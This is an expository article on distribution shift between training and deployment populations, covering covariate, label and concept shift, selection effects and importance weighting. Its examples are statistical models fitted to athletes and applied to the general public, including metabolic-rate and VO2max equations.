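# Distribution Shift Between the Training Population and the Deployment Population

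## Populations, distributions and the kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a statistical model and the data the model is later used on. It is common when the data describe people. For example, a hospital develops a risk score on its own patients and another hospital adopts it, or a sports scientist derives a formula from professional athletes and a gym applies it to its members. The group that supplied the examples is the training population, which many papers call the source. The group the model is used on is the deployment population, or target.

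A predictive model takes inputs X, such as a person's age, height or symptoms, and predicts an outcome Y, such as a diagnosis. To fit the model, an analyst adjusts its internal numbers to minimise the average error on the training examples. The fitted model therefore depends on the joint distribution of X and Y in the training population, meaning how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs there. In *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) distinguish the expected error over the training distribution, which training minimises, from the expected error over the deployment distribution, which users care about. The internal numbers that minimise one generally don't minimise the other. They study traffic lights, where a controller fitted to a junction with mostly north-south traffic does badly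 at one with mostly east-west traffic, but the same formulas apply to predictions about people.

### What a held-out test can show

Analysts usually check a model by setting aside a random part of the sample, say a fifth, fitting the model to the rest and measuring its error on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot catch a mismatch between the training and deployment populations, because the test set comes from the same population as the training data. If the sample contains only basketball players, so does the test set. A bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the error on new members of the training population.

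In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey explains that textbook methods rely on the assumption that conditions are the same in training and use, or that any difference doesn't matter. As long as nothing changes, models built on different assumptions can fit the data equally well, so an analyst cannot tell from good results under the original conditions which models would still work after a change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example of a sepsis prediction model that passes every test at the hospital that developed it and fails at another. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings there, a problem that no test on the first hospital's records could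 have revealed.

### Shape and parameters

Two populations can differ greatly in height and still have height distributions of the same shape. Suppose that professional basketball players have a mean height of 200 cm with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of the typical distance from the mean) of 9 cm, and that men in general have a mean of 176 cm and an SD of 7 cm. These figures are illustrative, but the gap is realistic. Sedeaud, Marc and colleagues (2014), in *Secular trend*, found that players in the NBA, the North American professional league, were 24.9 cm taller on average than the general US population in 2011. Suppose also that both groups' heights roughly follow the normal curve, which is a symmetrical bell. The bell is the shape of each distribution, and the mean and SD are its parameters, the numbers that set the curve's position and width.

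Statistical software keeps the two apart. The documentation page SciPy's *Continuous Statistical Distributions*, from a widely used scientific library, gives every distribution a location L and a scale S, and obtains any moved or stretched version from the standard one by replacing x with (x − L)/S. An online textbook from TU Delft describes the standard form in the same way, as the form with no parameters left except those that govern shape. For the normal curve L is the mean and S the SD, and the expression becomes the z-score:

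z = (x − mean) / SD

A z-score is the number of SDs by which a person stands above or below the mean of a particular group.

Suppose a program fitted to the players flags anyone above the players' 90th percentile as "tall". On a normal curve 90% of cases lie below z = 1.28, so the cut-off is 200 + 1.28 × 9, or about 211.5 cm. Out of 1,000 held-out players the program flags about 100, as it should. Among men in general the same cut-off lies at z = (211.5 − 176)/7, about 5 SDs above the mean, and the normal curve puts roughly one man in five million beyond it. A normal curve is unreliable that far out, but on any plausible curve the program would flag almost nobody. The 90th percentile for men in general is about 185 cm, which about 95% of the players exceed.

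A player who is 211.5 cm tall and an ordinary man who is 185 cm tall have the same z-score within their own groups. Here, one group's height distribution is a moved and stretched copy of the other's, which statisticians call a location-scale change.

Whether the program is wrong depends on what "tall" means. If it means too tall for a 211.5 cm door frame, the rule works as well for the public as for the players, although very few men in the public are that tall. If it means in the tallest tenth of one's own population, the rule misses nearly all the tall men in the public.

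The shape of a distribution can also change between populations. Sedeaud and colleagues also tracked the body mass of American football players in the NFL. From 1920 to 1949 the players' masses followed a normal curve. Between 1950 and 1979 the distribution had three peaks, and from 1980 to 2011 it had four, at 95, 110, 120 and 140 kg, as different positions came to require different bodies. Shifting and rescaling a distribution cannot turn one peak into four, so a z-score of 1.28 in the 1930s does not mark the same standing among players as it does in the 2000s.

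### Two ways to write the joint distribution

So far there has been one variable. With inputs and an outcome there are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) puts in a single line:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of person is. P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a person with given inputs, which is what most predictive models are built to estimate. P(Y) is how common the outcome is overall, and P(X|Y) describes the people who have a given outcome, for instance how many pneumonia patients cough. The standard kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes and which stays the same.

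In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer five years ahead from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes the number of heavy smokers. Leaving passive smoking aside, it does not change the risk for a person whose habits stay the same, so the correct prediction for that person does not change either.

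In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. ("Label" is the machine-learning word for the recorded outcome.) Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor whose makers trained it in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and who find in January that it returns far more positives. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common, but a pneumonia patient looks much the same in either month. Take coughing as the only input, and assume for illustration that 80% of pneumonia patients cough, that 10% of other patients do, and that the true rate in January is 5%:

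| | August | January |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia, P(Y) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Coughing among pneumonia patients, P(X\|Y) | 80% | 80% |
| Coughing among other patients, P(X\|Y) | 10% | 10% |
| Coughing among all patients, P(X) | 10.07% | 13.5% |
| Pneumonia among coughing patients, P(Y\|X) | 0.8% | 30% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to see in odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. If r is the rate of disease in training and p the rate in deployment, then, as *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) sets out, every patient's odds change by the same factor:

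new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [r / (1 − r)]

Here the factor is about 53. It raises the odds that a coughing patient is ill from 0.008 to 0.42, which is a probability of 30%. Because the factor is the same for everybody, the ranking of patients by their probability of illness does not change. A model used only to rank patients therefore needs no adjustment, but the probabilities it gives become far too low.

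In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same inputs call for a different prediction. For example, Sedeaud and colleagues note that a rise in body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) mostly reflects more fat in the general population but more muscle in athletes. A model trained on the public to estimate body fat from BMI will therefore overestimate a heavily muscled football player's body fat, however many members of the public were in the sample. The definition of the outcome can also change. Butler and colleagues cite the revision of the clinical criteria for sepsis, after which the same patient could receive a different label. Concept shift also occurs when classes are relative to a frame of reference. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles that count as "local" or "world" depending on where the newspaper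 is. "Tall" is also relative if it means the tallest tenth of one's own population.

Label shift also changes P(Y|X), but only through the overall rate of the outcome, and the formula above gives the new value. Concept shift has no such formula. Some authors reserve the term "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays fixed, while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires only that P(Y|X) change. The wider definition fits human populations better, since two groups that differ in the relation between inputs and outcome will nearly always differ in their inputs too.

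A change in P(Y|X) is also hard to define for inputs that occur in only one of the populations. In the illustrative figures, about 1% of men are shorter than 160 cm, and practically no professional players are. If there are no players of 155 cm, there is no relation between height and outcome among them to compare with the relation among other men of that height. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows formally that the usual definitions of a shift in P(Y|X) are ill-defined for such inputs. Many methods therefore require overlap, which means that every kind of person in the deployment population also occurs in the training sample.

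Pure covariate shift and pure label shift are probably the exception. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither alone is enough for common tasks, and Butler and colleagues say that mixed shifts are more common than not in healthcare. The pure types are still useful because each isolates an assumption that an analyst can state and sometimes check.

### A wrong definition of label shift

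Recent papers may define label shift with the wrong factor held fixed. Taschin and colleagues, for example, define it as a change in P(Y) while P(Y|X) stays the same. But P(Y), the overall rate of the outcome, is the average of P(Y|X) over the people present. So if P(Y) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, the mix of people must have changed, which is covariate shift.

The mistaken definition also excludes the outbreak it ought to describe. When P(X|Y) holds and the disease becomes more common, the factor in the odds formula is not 1, so P(Y|X) changes for every patient whose inputs leave any doubt about the diagnosis. A clinic that relied on this definition would keep estimating coughing patients' risk at 0.8% when the true figure was 30%. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, uses the correct definition. It creates label shift artificially by giving each class its own weight,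 which leaves p(x|y) unchanged and changes p(y|x) in proportion to the weights.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) contains a different error, a label shift in which P(X) stays fixed. In the table above, the share of coughing patients rises from 10.07% to 13.5% because more patients have pneumonia, although neither group of patients coughs more than before. This change in the inputs allows Lipton and colleagues to estimate the new rate of disease without new diagnoses.

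### Where the names come from

Sample selection bias, from econometrics, is the oldest of the terms. The economist James Heckman proposed a first solution in 1974, and his 1979 paper *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* is the usual reference. The bias arises when a person's chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome under study. Professional athletes are such a sample if the outcome is sporting performance, because they were selected for it. Storkey reserves the term for this kind of dependence and calls it covariate shift when selection depends on the inputs alone. Lipton and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends.

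Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 and proposed correcting for it by giving more weight to the kinds of training examples that are common in deployment. A 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues used "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and deployment. Most authors now call this "distribution shift". Label shift is called "prior probability shift" in the book and "target shift" elsewhere.

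### What may stay the same

In practice, an analyst often has training examples with known outcomes but only inputs from the deployment population. Suppose the clinic knows everything in the August column of the table, but for January knows only that 13.5% of patients are coughing. If it assumes that P(X|Y) has stayed the same, it must conclude that 5% of its patients have pneumonia. If it assumes instead that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, it must conclude that the extra coughs are mostly from colds and that about 0.13% of its patients have pneumonia. Both estimates fit the January data perfectly, although the first is about forty times the second.

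More records of the same sort would not settle the question. Lipton and colleagues call the task "impossible" without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes, and the main views differ on which assumption to make. One view assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, and another relies only on the shape of the distributions. A third relies on finding causes that work the same way everywhere. The most cautious view is that nothing may be assumed to stay the same until someone has collected outcomes in the new population.

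## How a model fitted to athletes goes wrong on the general public

A model fitted to athletes can predict badly for the general public even when the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both groups. The model's form may be too simple to express the relation, or the public may include people unlike anyone in the sample. In other cases the relation itself differs between the groups, either because of how people came to be athletes or because the model lacks a variable on which the groups differ. Exercise scientists have tested many equations across such groups, and their results show signs of all these problems, though it is often hard to tell which is which.

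### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the outcome is the square of the input for everybody, Y = X². Among athletes the input is normally distributed with mean 3 and variance 1, written N(3, 1), and among the public it follows N(1, 1). An analyst who doesn't know the relationship is quadratic fits a straight line to the athletes' data.

When the input is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the line with the smallest mean squared error has slope Cov(X, X²)/σ², which works out at 2μ. It passes through the point of averages, where x = μ and y = μ² + σ². The best line is therefore

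y = 2μx + σ² − μ²

The line fitted to the athletes is 6x − 8. The true value minus the predicted one is x² − (6x − 8), or (x − 3)² − 1. Between x = 2 and x = 4, where about 68% of the athletes lie, the line is never wrong by more than 1. Its mean squared error among athletes is 2, while the outcome's variance is 38, so the line accounts for 95% of the variance. A test on held-out athletes would give the same result.

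But the error grows with the square of the distance from the athletes' mean, and most of the public are far from that mean. The line predicts −8 for a person with x = 0, although a square cannot be negative.

| Mean squared error | Athletes, N(3, 1) | Public, N(1, 1) | Public, N(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' line, 6x − 8 | 2 | 34 | 145 |
| Group's own best line | 2 (6x − 8) | 2 (2x) | 32 (2x + 3) |
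| Group's average for everyone | 38 | 6 | 48 |

In the middle column, the athletes' line does worse than predicting the public's average for everyone. Its error is 34, of which 2 is unavoidable with any straight line. Another 16 comes from the slope, which is 6 instead of 2, and the remaining 16 comes from the level, because the average prediction is −2 and the average outcome is 2. The line does even worse when the spread is wider, as the last column shows.

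This is a pure covariate shift between two normal distributions. A bigger sample of athletes would not help, because 6x − 8 is already the best-fitting line for an unlimited number of athletes.

The general rule, from *Models as Approximations I* (2014), is that among populations with the same average outcome at each value of the input, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the relation is nonlinear. Its sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a misspecified model as one whose best-fitting parameters depend on that distribution. Standard regression theory doesn't reveal this problem. As *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains, the theory treats the inputs as fixed across repeated samples and only the outcomes as varying, so the distribution of the inputs has no role in it.

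An analyst who fitted a quadratic would find the true relation and make no error in either group. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves more generally that if the model's form can express the true relation, maximum likelihood finds the best predictor for the deployment population from training data alone. Maximum likelihood is the standard method of fitting a model, and it chooses the numbers that make the observed data most probable. No other method can guarantee a better rate of learning. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), giving more weight to the athletes who resemble the public, as Shimodaira proposed, is necessary only when the form is wrong.

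Even with the right form a shift has a cost, because the sample pins down the relation less precisely where it has few people. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on covariate shift, present the general formula for this cost. For a straight-line relation with one input, the average squared error due to sampling comes to

(noise variance / n) × [1 + (gap between the means² + deployment variance) / training variance]

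where n is the number of people in the sample. With the illustrative heights used earlier, a mean of 200 cm and an SD of 9 for players and 176 and 7 for men in general, the bracket is 2 when the model is used on players and 8.7 when it is used on the public. The analyst would need about 4.4 times as many players to predict equally well for the public, but a larger sample does solve the problem.

It is hard to say how often misspecification spoils real equations. In *External validation of VO2max prediction models*, Wiecha, Kasiak and colleagues (2023) tested 13 published equations for VO2max, the largest amount of oxygen a person can take up per minute during hard exercise, on 5,260 endurance athletes at a clinic in Warsaw. Two of the equations came from Nevill and colleagues, one that adds up the effects of its inputs and one that is allometric, meaning that it uses a power law. Among 1,282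 recreational male runners, the additive equation explained 21% of the variance and the allometric one 20%, and among highly trained men both explained 18%. Replacing the straight line with this power law didn't improve the predictions, so the main problem was probably something other than the straight line.

### People unlike anyone in the sample

Between x = 2 and x = 4, the line 6x − 8 and the curve x² differ by at most 1, so with some noise in the outcomes, both would fit a small sample of athletes from that range about equally well. At x = 0 they differ by 8, so predictions for people outside the athletes' range depend entirely on the assumed form. This is the problem of extrapolation, and Feng and Tian call a complete lack of overlap "not fixable in general".

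Equations for resting metabolic rate provide a real example. This rate is the energy the body uses at rest, in kilocalories (kcal) a day, and dietitians use it to work out how much a person should eat. Laboratories measure it from the oxygen a person breathes in, but the equipment is expensive and the test is slow, so practitioners often estimate it from weight, height and age instead. O’Neill, Corish and Horner (2023), in *Accuracy of Resting Metabolic Rate Prediction Equations in Athletes*, reviewed 29 studies that between them used 100 such equations. One of these is an equation that Watson and colleagues fitted to 66 female college athletes:

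rate = 88.1 + 2.53 × height (cm) + 8.42 × weight (kg) + 19.46 × age

For a 20-year-old woman who is 165 cm tall and weighs 65 kg, Watson's equation gives 1,442 kcal and the Mifflin equation, which is widely used for the general population, gives 1,421. For a 60-year-old woman of the same height and weight, Watson's equation gives 2,220 kcal and Mifflin's gives 1,224, because Watson's adds 19.46 kcal for every year of age and Mifflin's subtracts 4.92.

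Watson's athletes had a mean age of 19.7 years with an SD of 1.1, so the sample contained almost no information about the effect of age. Marra, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Resting energy expenditure in elite athletes*, fitted an equation to male athletes that typically missed by 150 kcal. If Watson's missed by about as much, a rough calculation gives its age coefficient a standard error of around 17 kcal a year, nearly as large as the coefficient itself. This imprecision does no harm among students, whose ages differ by a year or two, but over forty years the coefficient changes the prediction by 778 kcal.

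In an older example, De Lorenzo and colleagues fitted an equation for metabolic rate in 1999 to 51 Italian men who competed in water polo, judo or karate and weighed 78 kg on average. The De Lorenzo equation has no term for sex because the sample was all male, so using it for women is extrapolation. O'Neill and colleagues pooled four comparisons in female athletes and found that it overestimated their metabolic rate by 0.93 SDs, with close agreement between the studies.

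The equation also fails for heavier men, but the reason is less certain. In two studies whose male athletes weighed about 17 kg more on average than De Lorenzo's, its estimates were 12% and 13% too low. But 17 kg is only about 1.5 standard deviations in De Lorenzo's sample, so that sample probably included a few men of that weight. Two other possible explanations are that one of the studies measured bodybuilders, who carry unusual amounts of muscle, and that a straight line is the wrong form at high weights.

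### Why a narrow range lowers the correlation

Athletes in one sport tend to resemble one another. Suppose that each extra hour of weekly training raises a fitness score by 1 point, and that other factors add variation with an SD of 4.9 points. If athletes' training hours have an SD of 1 hour, the correlation between training and fitness among them is 1/√(1² + 4.9²), or 0.2. If the public's hours have an SD of 3, the correlation among the public is 3/√(3² + 4.9²), or 0.52. The slope and the typical prediction error are the same in both groups.

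The psychologist Robert Thorndike's correction does this conversion directly. If r is the correlation in the narrow group and k is the ratio of the wide group's SD to the narrow group's, then

r in the wide group = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.2 and k = 3, this gives 0.52 again. The formula holds only if the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere and membership of the narrow group depends only on the input.

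Restriction of range can mislead an analyst who judges inputs by their correlations, although it does not make predictions wrong. An input that looks almost useless among athletes may be valuable for the public. The same effect makes a general-population equation look worse when someone tests it on athletes.

In Wiecha and colleagues' results, an equation explained about half as much of the variance in VO2max within training levels as among all the male cyclists, though the relation between predicted and measured VO2max changed little. The equation, by Kokkinos and colleagues, is based on the power a cyclist produces. It explained 64% of the variance among all the men, but 35% among the 69 who were highly trained and 31% among the 429 recreational cyclists. When predicted VO2max rose by one unit, measured VO2max rose by 0.86 units in the highly trained group and 0.90 in the recreational group,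 compared with 0.77 to 0.83 in the three large age groups, which mix training levels. The scatter among recreational cyclists, 4.5 units, was also about the same as in those age groups.

That is expected here, since Wiecha and colleagues sorted the cyclists by a measure of power, which is close to the equation's input. The exception is the 81 least trained men, whose slope was only 0.11. That is far too low for a narrow range to explain, although the group is small.

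An equation's estimates can correlate strongly with measured values and still be too high or too low on average. *Cross-validation of generalised body composition equations with diverse young men and women* (2009) tested equations from the 1970s that estimate body fat from the thickness of skin folds. In 1,129 young Americans, the estimates correlated with X-ray measurements at 0.93 for men and 0.85 for women, but were too low by an average of 1.3 percentage points for men and 3.0 for women. They were too low for Hispanic men and women but too high for African-American men. The equations were developed on mostly white samples, so these errors may reflect a difference in body composition that skin folds do not capture. Part of the error may also come from the X-ray method, which defines body fat differently from the method used to develop the equations.

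### Selection on the outcome

The slope survives when people enter the sample according to the input, but not when they enter according to the outcome.

Suppose that ability in a sport is the sum of height and speed, each measured in standard deviations from the public's mean, and that height and speed are unrelated in the public. Each standard deviation of height adds 1 point of ability on average. If professional clubs sign the best tenth of the public, the best-fitting line for predicting ability from height among the players they sign has a slope of only 0.29. A short player has to be very fast to be signed, while a tall player can be signed with ordinary speed, so height seems to matter little among professionals.

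For the general public, this line has the wrong level as well as the wrong slope. It predicts an ability of 2.1 points for a man of average height, but the true average for such men is 0. If clubs had signed the tallest tenth instead, the slope among players would still be 1 and the line would be correct for everyone.

Selection of this kind also creates correlations between inputs that do not exist in the public. In the example, height and speed are uncorrelated in the public but have a correlation of −0.71 among the players. Selection can even reverse a real correlation. If taller men are somewhat faster, with a correlation of 0.3 in the public, the correlation among the best tenth is −0.52. A model fitted to these players would predict that taller men are slower, although in the public they tend to be faster. The statistician Joseph Berkson described the effect in 1946 using hospital patients.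 Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can appear related among hospital patients because either disease can put a person in hospital.

In *Predicting VO2max in competitive cyclists*, Jurov, Cvijić and Toplišek (2023) tested four equations on 496 male and 84 female competitors, whose sport selects people partly for their VO2max. Two of the equations, by Jones and by Fairbarn, use only age and body size and were developed on samples that excluded athletes. Among the men, their predictions had almost no correlation with measured VO2max (−0.04 and −0.05). Jones's predictions were also too low, by 9.9 units for men and 14.8 for women.

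Selection on the outcome would produce both of these results, since it flattens slopes and raises the selected group above what its inputs imply. The results could also arise because neither equation includes a measure of training, or because the male cyclists were on average just under 18, whereas the equations were based largely on adults. These data cannot show which of the three explanations is right.

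The two equations that use power output did much better, with correlations of 0.68 among men and about 0.9 among women, but one of them, Storer's, still overestimated the men's VO2max by 10.1 units. Extrapolation is a plausible cause, because Storer's subjects were sedentary adults who presumably never reached the power outputs of competitive cyclists. The exercise tests also differed, with Storer raising the load by 15 watts a minute and Jurov and colleagues raising it by 20 for most adults.

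### A variable the model lacks

Muscle uses more energy at rest than fat does, so two men of the same weight can have different metabolic rates. Write the true relation as

Y = a + bX + cM

where X is weight and M is fat-free mass, which is everything in the body except fat. If the model has no access to M, it fits the average outcome at each weight among athletes, and that average includes c times the fat-free mass athletes of that weight typically have. For a member of the public with the same weight the prediction is then too high by

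c × (athletes' average M at that weight − public's average M at that weight)

P(Y|X, M) is the same for athletes and the general public, but P(Y|X) differs. Whether a difference between populations counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. Adding M to the inputs would turn this case into covariate shift.

In *Current Predictive Resting Metabolic Rate Equations Are Not Sufficient*, Balci, Badem and colleagues (2021) came close to a direct test. They measured the resting metabolic rate of 25 male athletes from Turkish national teams and 20 sedentary men of similar age and body mass index. The athletes weighed 75 kg on average and the sedentary men 78 kg, and their average heights differed by 2 cm. The 1918 Harris-Benedict equation, which uses weight, height and age, predicted 1,864 kcal a day for both groups. The measured averages were 1,855 kcal for the athletes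 and 1,628 kcal for the sedentary men.

The next table compares these results with those of Marra and colleagues, who tested equations on 51 elite male athletes in Italy. The athletes' measured rate averaged 1,826 kcal a day. Each figure in the table is the average prediction minus the average measurement, in kcal a day.

| Equation | Fitted to | Elite men (Marra) | Male athletes (Balci) | Sedentary men (Balci) |
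|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris-Benedict | General population | −82 | +9 | +236 |
| Schofield | General population | −93 | −27 | +243 |
| Mifflin | General population | −141 | −78 | +144 |
| Owen | General population | −222 | −211 | +45 |
| De Lorenzo | Male athletes | +21 | +56 | +286 |

All five equations rely on weight, with or without height and age, so none of them can distinguish a muscular man from a sedentary man of the same size and age. In Balci and colleagues' study, the error for sedentary men is between 221 and 270 kcal higher than the error for athletes for every equation, regardless of the population it was derived from. For Harris-Benedict, the difference is 227 kcal with a standard error of about 58, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

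Fat-free mass explains part of the gap. The athletes had 4.6 kg more of it than the sedentary men, and an equation that ten Haaf and Weijs fitted to Dutch recreational athletes adds 22.8 kcal per kilogram, which would account for about 105 kcal. The five equations in the Turkish study that use fat-free mass also support this explanation, since their errors for the two groups differ by only 125 to 177 kcal. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the groups, errors in measuring body composition, or chance.

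### General equations on athletes

In Marra and colleagues' sample, every general-population equation gave estimates that were too low, by 3.9% to 11.3% on average. The athlete equations from earlier studies were closer. De Lorenzo's was 21 kcal too high, ten Haaf's was 60 kcal too high, and Wong's, which was fitted to Malaysian athletes, was 41 kcal too low. An unmeasured difference in muscle is the most natural explanation for this pattern.

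The advantage is smaller for individuals. All three athlete equations came within 10% of the measured rate for about 75% of the men, as did Harris-Benedict and Schofield. Only Mifflin, at about 65%, and Owen, at about 45%, did clearly worse. Marra and colleagues' own two equations reached 82% and 92%, but they were fitted to 75 men drawn at random from the same group of 126 as the test sample. The test men were held out but came from the same population, so the two equations' accuracy may not carry over to other athletes.

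The same caution applies to much of the literature that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed. In all eight studies that fitted their own equation and compared it with others, the new equation was the most accurate on average, within 1% of the measured rate. But the studies had largely derived and tested the equation on the same people, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well it would work on others.

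Averages across many studies can also hide large errors. Harris-Benedict looks nearly unbiased in the meta-analysis, with a pooled error of −0.14 SDs over 29 comparisons. But the errors varied far more between comparisons than chance would explain. The equation was too high by 1.50 SDs for recreationally active women and too low by 0.42 SDs for athletes at national level. Among men, it was too low by 0.91 SDs in the heavier groups and by 0.33 SDs in the lighter ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Extra muscle in heavy athletes could explain that difference, as could a curved relation between metabolic rate and weight or a shortage of very heavy people in the 1918 sample.

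The most reliable equation in the review was ten Haaf's, based on age, weight, height and sex. It had a pooled error of 0.04 SDs and put 80% of people within 10% of their measured rate, compared with 41% to 64% for the others. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to the people it was tested on being similar to those it was fitted to. They recommend choosing an equation fitted to a population that resembles the athlete. The evidence for ten Haaf's equation is thin because it comes from four studies with at most 204 participants, including the study that introduced it.

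### Athlete equations on non-athletes

Nearly all this research tests formulas from the general population on athletes. Few studies test the reverse, as when a gym applies a formula fitted to professional athletes to its members. O'Neill and colleagues included only studies of athletes, so their review has no sedentary groups. The closest is a study of recreational exercisers in Trinidad and Tobago, where the estimates from De Lorenzo's equation were 6% to 8% too high in three of the four groups and within 5% in the fourth, men with a body mass index above 25.

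Balci and colleagues applied De Lorenzo's equation to sedentary people. It overestimated the men's rate by 286 kcal and the women's by 387, the largest overestimate of the 12 equations for each sex. It came within 10% of the measured rate for 3 of the 20 men and 1 of the 28 women. Among male athletes the error was only 56 kcal, so most of the men's error appears when the equation is applied to sedentary people of similar size. Among female athletes the equation was already 231 kcal too high. That part of the error has to do with sex, and applying the equation to sedentary women added another 156 kcal.

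The equation's origin in athletes does not account for all of this error. Harris-Benedict, which came from the general population, also overestimated the same sedentary people's metabolic rates, by 236 kcal for men and 289 for women. Either these volunteers had unusually low metabolic rates or the device read low. It measured only oxygen and assumed a fixed ratio of carbon dioxide to oxygen, though earlier studies had found it accurate in healthy adults. The athletes' equation overestimated by about 50 kcal more than Harris-Benedict for men and 100 more for women. The difference in muscle would lead one to expect extra error in this direction, but a single equation tested on 48 sedentary people is not enough to establish how large the error would be for the general public.

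## Reweighting the sample when only the mix of people differs

Survey organisations often sample some groups more heavily than others on purpose. A health survey may draw half its sample from people over 65, who make up a fifth of the population, so that it has enough of them to study. The over-65s in the survey still represent their age group, because the organisation chose them at random from within it. Only the mix of ages differs from the population's, and the analyst can correct it by counting each older person less and each younger person more.

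The assumption that only the proportions of people change, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, is best supported when a person's chance of entering the sample depends only on the recorded inputs X. P(Y|X) in the sample must then equal P(Y|X) in the population. The assumption is also plausible, even if nobody designed the sampling this way, when the inputs are causes of the outcome. For example, a kilogram of muscle should use about as much energy in an athlete as in anyone else. Lipton and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Schölkopf and others, connect covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms.

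Reweighting fails when the groups differ in something nobody recorded. The sedentary men in Balci and colleagues' study already resembled the athletes in age, height and weight, so reweighting on those inputs would hardly reduce the extra error for them.

### Deriving the weights

Let p(x) be how common people with inputs x are in the training population, and q(x) how common they are in the deployment population. Then

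average error in deployment = sum over x of q(x) × (average error at x)

= sum over x of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × (average error at x)

If P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, so is a model's average error at each x. The last line is therefore an average over the training population, with each person's error multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

In the health survey, an older person has a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and a younger person has 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If a model's squared error averages 5 among older people and 1 among younger people, the plain average in the survey is 3. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 1, or 1.8, which is the correct average for the population. To fit a model for the population, the analyst minimises this weighted average instead of the plain one. The method requires overlap, because no weight can make up for a kind of person who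 is missing from the sample.

### When weighting helps and when it hurts

In the example where the outcome is x², athletes follow N(3, 1) and the public follows N(1, 1). Dividing one normal curve by the other gives

w(x) = exp(4 − 2x)

An athlete at the athletes' mean, x = 3, gets a weight of 0.14. One at x = 1 gets 7.4, and one at x = 0 gets 55. With an unlimited number of athletes, the weighted fit gives the line 2x, which is the best line for the public, and the mean squared error on the public falls from 34 to 2. A straight line can't match the curve everywhere, but the weighting puts the larger errors at values of x that few members of the public have.

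If the model can express the true relation, it has no such misses for weighting to move. The slides of *Lecture 3* show that the true parameters give the best expected fit at every value of x, so they also give the best fit for any mix of values. Weighted and unweighted fitting therefore estimate the same parameters, and weighting only adds noise. If the true relation were a straight line with some scatter, fitting it to athletes with the weights above would make the sampling error on the public e⁴ (about 55) times as large as it would be without them.

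*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved that the best weight is q(x)/p(x) when the model is misspecified and the sample is very large, and that equal weights are best when the model is correct. For samples of moderate size, the best choice lies in between, and the paper proposed a criterion for choosing it from the data.

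Given this result, one could argue that analysts should use a more flexible model instead of weights. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* argues that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, had already responded to this argument. A model that is too flexible for the sample gives unstable predictions, so the analyst has to choose a suitable level of flexibility. Analysts usually choose by comparing errors on held-out data, but under covariate shift those errors are wrong for the deployment population unless they are weighted. This response is convincing for small samples, where flexible models are more likely to be unstable, although weighting also makes estimates less stable in small samples.

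### How many people the athletes are worth

Half of the public has x below 1, but only about 230 people in a sample of 10,000 athletes do. About 16% of the public has x below 0, but only 13 or 14 of the athletes do, so those few unusual athletes have to represent a sixth of the public.

The mean square of the weights measures the loss of precision. Because the weights average 1, dividing the sample size by their mean square gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of people from the deployment population who would give an equally precise average. Here the mean square is e⁴, or about 55, so 10,000 athletes give about the same precision as 180 people from the deployment population.

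The line's slope is harder to estimate than an average, because the athletes with the largest weights also lie furthest from the weighted line. The correct slope is 2, and with 10,000 athletes the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.5. Even so, the weighted line would have an expected squared error of about 4.5 on the public, far below the unweighted line's 34.

A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. For normal distributions with training variance σₚ² and deployment variance σ_q², the weights have infinite variance if σ_q² is at least 2σₚ². If the public follows N(1, 4), for example, the weights still average 1 in theory, but in any real sample a few extreme athletes dominate the fit, and the effective sample size formula gives zero.

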